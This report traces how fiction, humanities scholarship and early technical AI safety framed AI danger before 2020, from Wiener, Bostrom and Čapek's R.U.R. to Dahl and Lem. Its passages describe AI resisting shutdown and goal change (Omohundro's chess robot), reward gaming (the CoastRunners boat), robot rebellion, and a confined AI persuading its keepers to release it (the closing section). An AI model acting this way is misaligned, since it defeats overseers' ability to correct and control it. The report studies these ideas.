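# How the humanities, literature and fan communities framed AI danger before large language models

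## Who was writing about AI danger before 2020

Before 2020, several groups with different occupations and different readers wrote about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Novelists, playwrights, humanities scholars and amateur fiction writers wrote mostly about who would own the machines, whom the machines would watch or replace, and how easily people would mistake imitation for thought. A smaller group of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists wrote mostly about a very capable machine that pursues the wrong goal. Each group framed the danger differently. In this report, a framing is an account of who or what causes a harm, how it happens, and what would remedy it.

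Literary writers had been writing about the subject the longest. Karel Čapek published a play about factory-made workers in 1920, Roald Dahl and Stanisław Lem wrote comic stories about machines that produce fiction and verse, and by the 2010s Charles Stross and Ted Chiang were describing the corporation as the dangerous AI. Critical theorists, who study whose power culture and technology serve, came to the subject through feminism and the study of race. Donna Haraway is the best known of the early ones. Other scholars in the humanities and social sciences, such as Shoshana Zuboff, wrote about surveillance. Some critics came from engineering. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chat program ELIZA in the 1960s, and Philip Agre, who took a doctorate in AI, both became critics of the field that trained them. Fan writers also addressed the subject in fan fiction, stories that use characters or settings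 from existing works and that readers share, usually unpaid. One of them set a story about a runaway AI in the world of *My Little Pony*.

The comparison stops at 2020 because large language models began to reach the public that year. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write and converse. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then on, anyone with a theory about machine prose or machine deceit could test it on a real system. The models also complicate the record because the text they first learn from (in pretraining), before developers shape their behaviour (in post-training), includes old stories and essays about AI. Writers before 2020 had mostly never used such a system, and few can have expected one to learn from their work. The cutoff is rough, since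 newspapers had already covered GPT-2 in 2019.

### The technical argument, from Good to Russell

Technical AI safety is research on how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Its central argument took about fifty years to put together.

This writing began with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human ability far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last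 invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not dwell on this condition. The paper is hopeful, and Good opened the abstract by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the question of what such a machine would want. In 2003 Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, social skills included. Corporations and the scientific community did not qualify. They are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, Bostrom wrote, and at many tasks they do worse than one person. (Stross and Chiang would later treat the corporation as an artificial agent all the same.)

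The same paper contains the paperclip maximizer, the best-known thought experiment in the field. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in its goal system. It turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In the same paragraph, Bostrom also warned that the makers might deliberately build a superintelligence that serves only themselves, a danger readers remember less often. Most of the humanities writers would have ranked that danger first.

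Bostrom's machine resists any attempt to change its goal. The paper's reason is that an agent with goal X, if it foresees that a change would give it goal Y instead, will judge the change by X and refuse it. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, extended this argument to advanced AI systems of any design. Omohundro argued that all of them would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that appear unless the designers deliberately counteract them.

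Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk*, from March of the same year, applies the idea to a robot whose goal is to win chess games. If someone turns the robot off, it can't play any more games, so it places almost no value on that outcome and will act to prevent it. It will also protect its goal, because if someone rewrites that goal, it will later pursue something other than chess. More energy, matter and computing time would let it play more or better chess, so it has a reason to take them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process. The robot behaves, in Omohundro's words, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody programmed fear or greed into it.

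*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated two theses that gave this reasoning the form in which people still debate it. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. On this view, a machine could be clever enough to take over the world and still not see that paperclips are not worth it. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent could have without any moral sense. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, because those things help with nearly anything. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them.

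Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, while convergence is a claim about what is likely, given a capable agent with a goal that reaches into the future. Bostrom acknowledged that orthogonality does not make it easy to give a machine any particular goal. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to a wide audience. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a philosophy blog, identified a weakness in the book, which apparently never defines a final goal and defends orthogonality by appealing to an AI whose final goals are stable and overwhelming. Orthogonality requires only that someone could build such an AI, but a forecast also needs a reason to think that the systems people do build will have goals of that kind.

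Two later works brought the subject nearer to ordinary engineering. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a cleaning robot. Even without superintelligence, the robot could knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the basic error is giving a machine a fixed objective. He proposed machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it has got something wrong.

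Researchers now use "alignment" to mean the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when it goes against the intentions of the people it works for.

### The boat that did not finish the race

The specification problem is the gap between the goal written into a system and the goal its makers meant. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a real example, an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

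The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, though most people understand its goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

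The arithmetic is easiest to follow with the human average set at 100.

| | Points from targets (the goal as written) | Finishes the race (the goal as meant) |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 100 | Yes |
| The agent | 120 | No |

Training used only the middle column, where 120 beats 100. A bonus of more than 20 points for crossing the finishing line would have made racing the better choice, at least for an agent that could race as well as people do. That repair is trivial once somebody has seen the lagoon, but nobody knew about the 20-point gap beforehand.

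DeepMind (2020) later diagnosed the problem more exactly. The points for targets were a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a number to each position on the course and rewards the agent with the number for the position it reaches minus the number for the one it left. If one buoy has the number 10 and the next has 15, the trip out earns 5 points and the trip back loses 5. A full circle then earns nothing (ignoring any discount for delay), whereas each lap of the lagoon earned new points.

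*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proved that careful wording of rewards has limits. It calls a true reward and its stand-in unhackable if raising the stand-in can never lower the true reward. If the agent may choose any strategy, including ones that involve chance, a pair can be unhackable only when one of the rewards is constant, meaning it ranks no behaviour above any other. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the range of strategies is narrower. Clark and Amodei had already suggested avoiding hand-written rewards by letting the agent imitate human players or having people judge its attempts. Human feedback has since become a standard part of post-training for language models.

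The boat supports one step in the technical argument by showing that an optimiser can exploit the difference between a score and the purpose behind it, without ill will or much intelligence. It did not try to stop anyone from switching it off, and it acquired nothing, so it is no evidence for instrumental convergence.

### Wiener's two warnings

Norbert Wiener had described the specification problem more than half a century earlier and illustrated it with stories. He was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, begins with programs that play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a learning program could beat the person who had programmed it. This refuted the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its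 maker put into it. Wiener also saw a problem of speed, since people might not understand what a machine was doing until it had finished.

Some of Wiener's examples are industrial and military. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game could win on points even if the nation did not survive. Other examples come from children's stories and horror fiction. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200, and a factory official brings him the money as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable needs to check beforehand that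 "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people actually want. Russell quotes the warning in *Human Compatible*. On LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early safety argument took place, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes that the article overlaps strongly with the forum's own themes.

Wiener returned to the tales a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), arguing that magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Wiener expected automation to be literal-minded too, even where the machines could learn, and thought failsafe devices would help only against dangers that somebody had already understood. The book also blames people, whom Wiener called gadget worshipers. They are masters who like machines because a machine never talks back, and Wiener used Čapek's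 play *R.U.R.* to illustrate the subordinates they want. Their other motive, which is harder to prove, is that a device with a reputation for objectivity lets them avoid responsibility for a terrible decision. Wiener thought that the official who launched an atomic war would ease his conscience this way.

Wiener's political thinking is plainest in the earliest of the three works, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). There Wiener discussed a *machine à gouverner*, a computer that would run the state, imagined by the Dominican friar Père Dubarle. In the revised edition, he dismissed the fear that such a machine might take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude. He feared instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everybody else. He also counted organisations as machines when they use people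 as cogs and levers, and warned that a monkey's paw of skin and bone is quite as deadly as one of steel. His examples were bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations.

A single chapter therefore contained both framings, that a machine may carry out the wrong wish to the letter and that the machine may be a company. Later technical writers mostly kept only the first, and humanities writers mostly kept only the second. The division is imperfect, since Bostrom's worry about makers who serve only themselves belongs with Wiener's worry about Dubarle's machine, but it is accurate enough to organise a comparison.

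### Stories as evidence

Wiener openly argued from fairy tales, but the next generation on the technical side was much less comfortable with fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and the most prolific early writer on LessWrong, coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He set out the idea in full in October 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he complained that more than half the time, people who heard about advanced AI replied by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

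Part of the objection is that a likely future may not make a good story. Yudkowsky borrowed Bostrom's point that nobody makes films about humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch, even though such an extinction may be far more probable than a war that human heroes win. A deeper problem is that stories contain no probabilities. Yudkowsky parodied a story that did include them, giving the hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. An author has to choose one, and after many such choices the future looks like a single, detailed sequence of events.

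The evidence needed to support that detail can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Yudkowsky treated the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, one possibility among 2 to the power of 100. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these to four candidates, and only then would it make sense to ask about this one in particular. Someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all of that narrowing. The question also frames the debate in advance by bringing to mind robot armies and a contest between us and them. Yudkowsky thought the worst effect was that other people's imaginations stop readers from using their own.

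*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post hostile to the futurists around Yudkowsky, treated their wariness of arguing from fiction as part of a wider trend. It pointed to similar unease in bioethics about how much that field relies on invented stories. Technical AI safety relies on them too. The chess robot that breaks into other computers and the paperclip factory that spreads through space are short fictions, with a protagonist and a plot but no probabilities. The paperclip maximizer also steers discussion much as Yudkowsky said *The Matrix* does, by focusing attention on one machine and one honest mistake and leaving out the company that sells the paperclips.

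The technical side has a partial defence, because a thought experiment states its premises and a reader can reject one of them, which is harder to do with a novel. Yudkowsky's essay also names a related fallacy, arguing from imaginary evidence, which means treating the predicted ending of a hypothetical case as proof of the prediction. By that standard, the paperclip story shows that skilled pursuit of a worthless goal is conceivable, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires, but it doesn't show how likely the disaster is. Similarly, "The Monkey's Paw" makes a mechanism easy to see, but evidence that the mechanism operates has to come from elsewhere, as it did with the boat that went round its lagoon. Yudkowsky's objection is sound against anyone who cites a film as a forecast, but it doesn't apply to Wiener, who used the tales to explain a fault and argued separately that the fault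 was real.

### Five questions for each case

The rest of the comparison covers eight cases, beginning with Čapek's robots. For each, we ask who does the harm, how it comes about, what remedy follows, what technical safety researchers said about the same danger, and what has happened since, up to late 2026. In the case of the paperclip maximizer, a machine does the harm because of a mistake in its goal, and the remedy is better design. In the case of Dubarle's governing machine, as Wiener saw it, the people in charge do the harm through the power that the machine adds to theirs, and the remedy is some check on those people.

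The question about what has happened since needs the most care, because the cases were chosen with hindsight. Anyone who looks for old warnings about AI in 2026 already knows which ones have aged well, and will tend to leave out the rest. Eight successes picked this way would not show that novelists or scholars predict better than engineers do, or better than chance. A writer who looks prophetic on one subject may also look less so on another. Some twenty pages after the passage on literal-minded magic in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener judged that the best anyone could hope for from machine translation was a system that let an expert linguist get through more work, with the linguist still checking the output.

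## Robots made and sold by a company in Čapek's R.U.R.

Nearly sixty years before Karel Čapek's play, Samuel Butler argued that machines would come to rule people because people found them so useful. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a well-known novelist, sent the argument to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* borrowed Darwin's theory of natural selection, then less than four years old. Butler wrote that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, much as animals and plants are selected by nature. People copy and improve the machines that serve them and drop the others. Butler's examples included the watch, which he said had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

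In Butler's account, people lose control through their own work, as more and more of them spend their lives tending machinery. The machines don't have to want anything. Butler expected them to be free of ambition, jealousy and avarice, and to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, since they would still need someone to feed, repair and build them. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He added that if anyone objected that this was impossible, it only proved that "the mischief is already done".

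The letter is partly a joke, and one footnote treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ. But Butler reworked its argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines. A treatise in the novel, "The Book of the Machines", adds that people suffer for neglecting machines or using inferior ones. Anyone who gives up machines therefore suffers while the neighbours keep using theirs, so nobody wants to stop first. Recent research on the gradual loss of human control describes much the same mechanism.

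Butler's machines have users but no manufacturer with a price list. Čapek added one.

### From cheap labour to the last birth

The play was staged in Prague in 1921. The English stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), opens in the head office of an island factory, where Harry Domin, the general manager, is dictating business letters, including one about an order for fifteen thousand robots. The robots are made of flesh, and *Issues in Science and Technology* quotes an essay in which Čapek protested that they are not "made of sheet metal and cogwheels". The factory mixes them from artificial living matter and spins their nerves in a mill. Domin explains that the best worker is the cheapest one. An engineer, young Rossum, designed the robots by going through human anatomy and leaving out whatever did not contribute to work.

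Busman, the commercial manager, says a robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. According to the chief engineer, Fabry, it replaces two and a half workmen. A man would therefore have to work for 0.3 cents an hour to match its running costs. Bread in the play has fallen to two cents a pound, so he would need almost seven hours to earn a pound. Busman says that factories that do not buy robots at once will "go pop like chestnuts". Domin admits that all the world's workers will lose their jobs, but he expects that within ten years goods will be so plentiful that they will have practically no price, and nobody will need a wage.

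The second act takes place ten years later. By then, workmen in America have revolted and smashed robots, and people have given the robots firearms to use against the workmen. Governments have bought robots as soldiers and used them in many wars. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians, evidently on their commander's orders. Domin calls all this a passing trouble. The same bundle of newspapers also reports a week with no births.

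Dr Gall, who runs the firm's physiological department, can't explain why births have stopped, except that so many robots have made people superfluous. In a fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the builder Alquist blames idleness. Nobody has to work any longer, or look after children or the poor, and he thinks this paradise is a curse. Neither man offers a biological cause. Taken literally, the infertility is the least plausible step in the plot, but it turns a story about wages into one about extinction before any robot has rebelled.

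Gall tells Helena, Domin's wife, that the universities are now petitioning for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse. Governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers are ordering them "like mad". Gall says the public would stone anyone who proposed stopping production, because it is more convenient to let robots do the work. (The petitions appear in the 1923 version but not in the fuller translation. In both, Alquist accuses the shareholders of caring only about dividends.) When Domin believes that a robot revolt has just failed, he plans to expand by building a factory in every country to make "National Robots" that speak different languages and hate one another, so that they can never unite.

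An act of sympathy helps cause the robots' successful revolt. Helena came to the island on behalf of a Humanity League that wanted to free the robots. She later persuaded Gall to make some of them more like people, hoping they would understand people better and hate them less. Three years before the revolt, Gall began to alter what he calls their irritability. Helena has put one of the altered robots, Radius, in the library to read everything, and he tells her he wants to be master over people. Robots in Le Havre form an organisation and call on robots everywhere to kill all human beings, spare the factories and go back to work.

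Helena burned the only two copies of the formula for making robots that morning because she wanted the factory to close, not knowing that the directors meant to bargain with it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal but cannot make a single new robot, and within twenty years the last of them will wear out. Čapek leaves one hope in a male and a female robot who have fallen in love. Alquist sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

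### The directors' argument over blame

While the robots surround the house, the directors argue about who is to blame. Hallemeier, who runs the robots' training, blames only the robots. Gall, who has already cursed Europe for teaching robots to fight, confesses to changing their design. Helena insists that he did it only because she asked. Alquist blames everyone in the room: "For our own selfish ends, for profit, for progress, we have destroyed mankind."

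Busman, who has been doing the accounts, rejects Gall's confession because Gall altered only a few hundred robots, or about one in every million, which Busman considers too few to matter. He blames the firm's total output, which was so large that the robots were bound to become stronger than people. He denies that the managers ever chose that number: "It's the demand that controls the output." In the fuller translation, he then says that every greedy little order "added its own pebble to the avalanche".

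His arithmetic does not show that Gall was blameless. Radius, who leads the attack on the island, is one of the altered robots. In the fuller translation, Gall also mentions a special robot called Damon, bought by a firm in Le Havre, where the robots first organise. A few hundred leaders are enough when hundreds of millions of robots, many of them trained soldiers, are already in place to follow them. There might have been no revolt without the altered robots, but the police could have handled one if the firm had sold far fewer robots. The firm could have quickly scrapped Gall's few hundred if anyone had known about them, whereas cutting sales would have meant defying its shareholders, its customers and several armies.

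### Three dangers and the technical account

In the play, machines take over people's work, market pressure keeps the company from stopping production, and the machines rebel. These three dangers are easy to confuse.

The robots in the play replace human workers by doing exactly what their buyers want. In the technical sense they are well aligned with their owners, and making them more reliable would only make them sell faster. Before 2020, technical safety researchers mostly left job loss to economists. The researchers' usual remedy, a better-designed goal, does not help a worker who has lost his job. The remedies in the play are social. Domin relies on abundance, while Alquist prays for mankind to return to work.

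The company in R.U.R. has a secret formula and no competitor, so it should be able to pause, but the market keeps it producing. Factory owners will go bankrupt if they alone refuse to buy robots, governments fear one another's armies, and shareholders want their dividend. The nearest technical counterpart is Bostrom's discussion of races in *Superintelligence*, where the pressure comes instead from rival projects that skimp on safety to finish first. Čapek's version is Butler's trap with a company selling the machines, and solving the technical problem of control would not remove it.

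The rebellion is the part of the play that most resembles the danger technical researchers describe, but it works differently. In the first act, Domin offers to have his typist, a robot called Sulla, cut open to prove that she is artificial, and she agrees. By Omohundro's reasoning, a robot with the goal of typing letters should object, because it couldn't type after being dissected. Sulla doesn't object, because she carries out tasks without any goal beyond them. Omohundro's argument applies only to machines with goals that outlast a single task.

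Čapek came closest to that argument in a remark about maintenance. Well before Helena asks for any change, Gall is working on nerves that feel pain. The robots break their fingers and smash their heads without noticing, and the damage costs money, so Gall wants to give them "automatic protection". Self-preservation therefore begins as a product improvement, made because a worker that stays intact gets more done, which is the same reason technical writers give.

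Gall later gives the robots something closer to resentment. Radius despises people because they give orders and do nothing. When Alquist asks why the robots killed everyone, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and tells him to "read history." Omohundro's chess robot would be dangerous without a grievance or a human example to follow, and treating it kindly would not make it safer.

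Gabriel Recchia's chapter in *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection of essays on intelligent machines in literature and film, draws a similar contrast. According to Henrickson's (2020) review of the book, Recchia writes that machines on screen usually go wrong through haywire circuits and rebellion. His example of a real failure is a system that throws a pancake to keep it in the air for as long as possible, which is the same sort of mistake the boat made when it circled its lagoon. Recchia regrets that films so rarely show such failures, though he allows that the "evil overlord" theme might strike some people as a legitimate worry, given what companies and states do with AI.

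In the epilogue of Čapek's R.U.R., the robots have overthrown their owners and the human race is dead, but the robots still follow the old production targets. Nine million spindles run day and night, and there is no room left to store the output. When Alquist asks whom it is for, Radius says the robots had thought it was for future generations, but they now know they cannot reproduce.

### Slaves or workers

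The word "robot" can suggest either a forced labourer or a worker, and the revolt depends on that ambiguity. It comes from the Czech *robota*, which The Conversation's *AI slaves* translates as "forced labour" or "serf", while the synopsis printed with the 1923 English version gives "worker". In the first act, Helena proposes paying the robots wages, as a worker might want, and the directors are amused. Domin has no doubt that the robots are forced labour. When Helena says that a town council "engaged" some robots, he corrects her because the council bought them. Just before his death he still defends his dream of an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves".

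Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020), a chapter in *AI Narratives*, argues that throughout history the people who achieved a life of ease did so by passing their work on to an exploited underclass. In Dihal's view, machines raise a special moral problem only when they have minds as well as muscle power, and if human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be right to do so too. The chapter sets *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels beside the long history of slave revolts. In a passage that Henrickson quotes, Dihal concludes that uprising stories are not about the technology at all and "reflect much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools".

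This reading explains much of the play, including the robots' manifesto, which borrows the language of workers' revolutions so closely that Domin asks who taught them such phrases. It also changes the remedy, because if the wrong lies in owning a mind, better control over robots only makes it worse. On that view, Domin's National Robots are the ugliest idea in the play. But Dihal's argument depends on the robots having minds that can be wronged by bondage, and Čapek left that uncertain. Sulla does not seem to mind anything. Gall has to add the capacity to suffer, first for industrial reasons and then for Helena, so the robots may have become slaves only when they gained that capacity.

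The revolt is the weakest of the three dangers as a forecast, and Dihal would not ask anyone to read it as one. It shows how people imagine those who work for them. It gives no reason to expect a real system to resent its work, and a system without resentment could still be dangerous.

### The labour forecast so far

The prediction about work is easier to check. Alquist says in the first act that all the workers in the world will be unemployed, and Domin agrees. From the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 through 2025, unemployment in the United States stayed below 5 percent, which is low by the standards of the past fifty years.

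The figure rules out anything like Alquist's prediction having come true in the United States by then, but it is much less informative about smaller effects. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it does not measure falls in pay or moves to worse jobs. Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would not solve this problem, because the count depends on what companies choose to say. A firm that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and another may keep quiet about AI's role. Neither measure directly captures the jobs that employers never advertise because software now does the work. A slowdown in hiring would also be hard to interpret, since employers who are nervous about the economy stop hiring too.

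Many of the jobs that people usually regard as most exposed to AI are office jobs, in fields such as marketing, graphic design and customer service. The robots in R.U.R. also do office work, although the play is known as a story about factory hands. The firm's clerks and Domin's typist are robots, and the only man the robots spare is a builder.

Čapek's workers become unemployable when a robot can do any job for less than the price of a worker's bread. That has not happened yet, so a low unemployment rate does not refute his economics either. As long as some necessary tasks still need people, cheaper machines can raise or lower the demand for those people, and an overall unemployment rate cannot show how long that will last.

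## Machines that write like authors in Dahl and Lem

Writers joked about writing machines long before anyone could build one. SF Encyclopedia's entry on machines that write fiction, *Wordmills*, starts with Jonathan Swift, whose *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) includes an engine for composing textbooks. Most such stories mock other people's writing as so formulaic that a machine could have produced it. Roald Dahl and Stanisław Lem both used the joke, but they also considered what would happen if the machine worked. Dahl wrote about money and ownership, while Lem was more interested in the effect on readers.

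### Grammar as arithmetic

Dahl published "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" in the collection *Someone Like You* (1953), when a computer filled a room. Its main character, Adolph Knipe, has just helped an electrical firm build a very fast calculating machine, but he would rather be an author. In ten years he has written 566 short stories, and every magazine has rejected them. *The Golden Contract* (Fells, 2016) quotes the page in Knipe's typewriter, which opens on a dark and stormy night with rain pouring down "like cats and dogs".

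Knipe notices that English grammar has almost mathematical rules. He reasons that, given the words and the meaning, there is only one correct order, so a calculating machine could arrange words instead of numbers. He plans one memory for vocabulary and another for plots, and has a folder of three or four hundred plots ready to feed in. A second folder holds long, obscure words, because he believes nearly every writer uses one in each story to seem clever. Annemarie Bridy's *Coding Creativity* (2012), a law article on machine authorship, also highlights an adjustable coordinator between the two memories that lets Knipe choose any style by pressing a button.

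The theory that grammar allows only one correct word order is wrong. "She gave him the book" and "she gave the book to him" are both correct and mean the same thing, and a writer's style consists largely of choices like that. A modern language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks from the likely ones, rather than looking for one correct order. Dahl's coordinator also obscures the hard part of the problem, which is learning an author's style. The finished machine can write like Hemingway or Joyce, but a store of verbs and plots contains no information about how Hemingway wrote, so somebody or something would have had to read him.

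Dahl worked out the business plan more carefully. Knipe's boss, Mr Bohlen, sees no use for the machine until he hears that magazines pay about $1,000 for a story, and sometimes $2,500. Knipe has counted about forty big stories sold each week, worth about $40,000 in total. The machine can write a story of five thousand words in thirty seconds, so it could meet the whole week's demand in twenty minutes. Open Culture's *When Roald Dahl Wrote a Story Predicting the Rise of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Knipe, who admits that the quality may be inferior but thinks this unimportant: "It's the cost of production that counts." Bohlen finally agrees when Knipe offers to put Bohlen's name on some of the better stories.

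### The golden contract

Six months later the machine works, and the two men set up a literary agency to sell its stories. They move on to novels, which the machine writes in about fifteen minutes each. The operator controls theme, style, tension, humour and passion while the machine runs, and Bohlen's first novel comes out too "fruity" because he pressed too hard on the passion buttons.

Knipe still thinks there is too much competition, so he decides to absorb the other writers by offering each a lifetime income in return for a promise never to write again and the use of their name on the machine's work. At first writers are reluctant or even aggressive. Knipe then concentrates on mediocre ones, and finds that the easiest to persuade are older writers who have run out of ideas and taken to drink. One wealthy woman signs because she can see that the machine writes better than she does. After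 its first full year, the machine produces at least half of all the novels and stories published in English. The narrator turns out to be a writer with nine starving children, whose hand is creeping towards the contract. In the last line, quoted in part on the website Roald Dahl Fans, he prays for the strength "to let our children starve".

In Dahl's story, lost income and concentrated ownership are separate harms. The contract gives writers who sign it an income for life, but it also completes the concentration of ownership. Readers now get half their fiction from one firm without knowing it, and someone who compares two favourite novelists may be comparing two settings of the same machine. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) had already described novel-writing machines run by a government. Julia works on them in the Fiction Department of the Ministry of Truth, which produces cheap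 entertainment from a few standard plots. The Party doesn't need to buy out novelists because it allows no rival publisher.

Bridy suggests that readers can also take Dahl's story as satire on magazine editors, who by 1953 were already choosing fiction mechanically, by formula. That reading makes the story less of a forecast, but it helps explain why Knipe succeeds. His machine has buttons for the styles of particular magazines, and they are useful only because each magazine wants the same thing every week.

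The only remedy in the story is for each writer to refuse alone, which ruins the writer and barely affects Knipe. Butler described the same trap in *Erewhon*. Dahl did not consider a union, but in 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it.

### Lem's history of a literature without people

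Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, published in Polish in 1973, is a collection of introductions to books that do not exist. One of them introduces "A History of Bitic Literature", a five-volume scholarly work whose second edition is dated 2009. Bitic literature is any writing whose real author is not human. Lem's invented professors trace it from clumsy wordplay to texts that no person can follow.

The machines' writing begins by accident, when engineers discover that advanced machines need rest periods and that a resting machine goes on producing words without instructions. People dismiss the output as mumbling or "machine dreams". At the lowest level the machines know how words are built but little else, so one defines a horseman as a centaur and a piglet as a filthy rooming house. The professors explain that the world is the real thing for people, whereas language is the real thing for these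 machines.

The next stage is imitation, or "mimesis", which grows out of translation. Lem's translating machines turn a text into a shape in a "conceptual space" and build the translation from that shape, rather than working word by word. One group of machines, assigned to translate Dostoevsky's collected works into English, spends a rest period writing a new Dostoevsky novel in Russian, *The Girl*. A scholar who receives the typescript has no doubt that it is authentic, although he knows that Dostoevsky never wrote such a book.

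According to the professors, Dostoevsky's work forms a ring in the conceptual space, with a gap between *The Possessed* and *The Brothers Karamazov*. The machines closed the gap without needing to reconstruct his personality. The professors also argue that *The Girl* is more truly a work by Dostoevsky than *The Emperor*, a novel he left unfinished, because in *The Emperor* he was attempting something beyond his abilities.

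Mimesis works only when an author has left something unsaid, perhaps because of an early death or a lack of courage. If the author has already exhausted a central obsession, the machines produce only echoes of the existing work. They can write the final chapters of *The Castle*, but they get nothing else from Kafka. Later machines analyse the great philosophers. One eminent thinker reads a machine's critique of his work and cries, "This one has really read me!" Manufacturers sell the results of these analyses as ornaments, including a Kant set in amber.

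In the last stage, "apostasy", the machines keep human language and drop everything else that is human. One school holds that no number equals itself. The professors can guide readers through the lower level of this writing but cannot understand the upper level themselves. People can ask other machines to explain it, but the machinery required grows exponentially as the texts get harder, so at some point explanation becomes impossible.

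The professors are calm about this. They argue that astronomers know they will never fully understand the universe and do not complain, so nobody should mind failing to understand something that people made. The comparison is weaker than they think, because an astronomer loses nothing by failing to explain a galaxy, while someone who acts on a text they cannot follow lets its author, human or machine, decide for them.

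Lem's professors have little sympathy for writers who lose their income. They report that once imitation becomes an industry, it puts only the makers of trivial literature, such as thrillers, pornography and science fiction, out of work, and that this need not upset "an honest humanist". Lem, himself a famous science fiction writer, was more serious about quantity. In the book's introduction he wrote that a million Shakespeares would make the same furious din as a herd of buffalo. Dahl's flood of machine-written books does damage because the books are cheap, but Lem's would do damage even if every book were a masterpiece, because nobody could read them all or tell which mattered.

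### GPT-2 and the fear of persuasive text

Before 2020, technical safety researchers seldom thought of a machine as an author. They treated text mainly as the channel through which a dangerous system would give answers or influence people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed the risk that an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, might use its answers to manipulate the person asking. Yudkowsky had acted out a similar danger in 2002. He played a confined AI over a text connection, and two people who had been sure they would keep it confined agreed to let it out. He kept the conversations secret, so others cannot judge what persuaded the two to agree. The usual remedy was to let the system write fewer words to fewer readers, whereas Knipe's business needs as many words and readers as possible.

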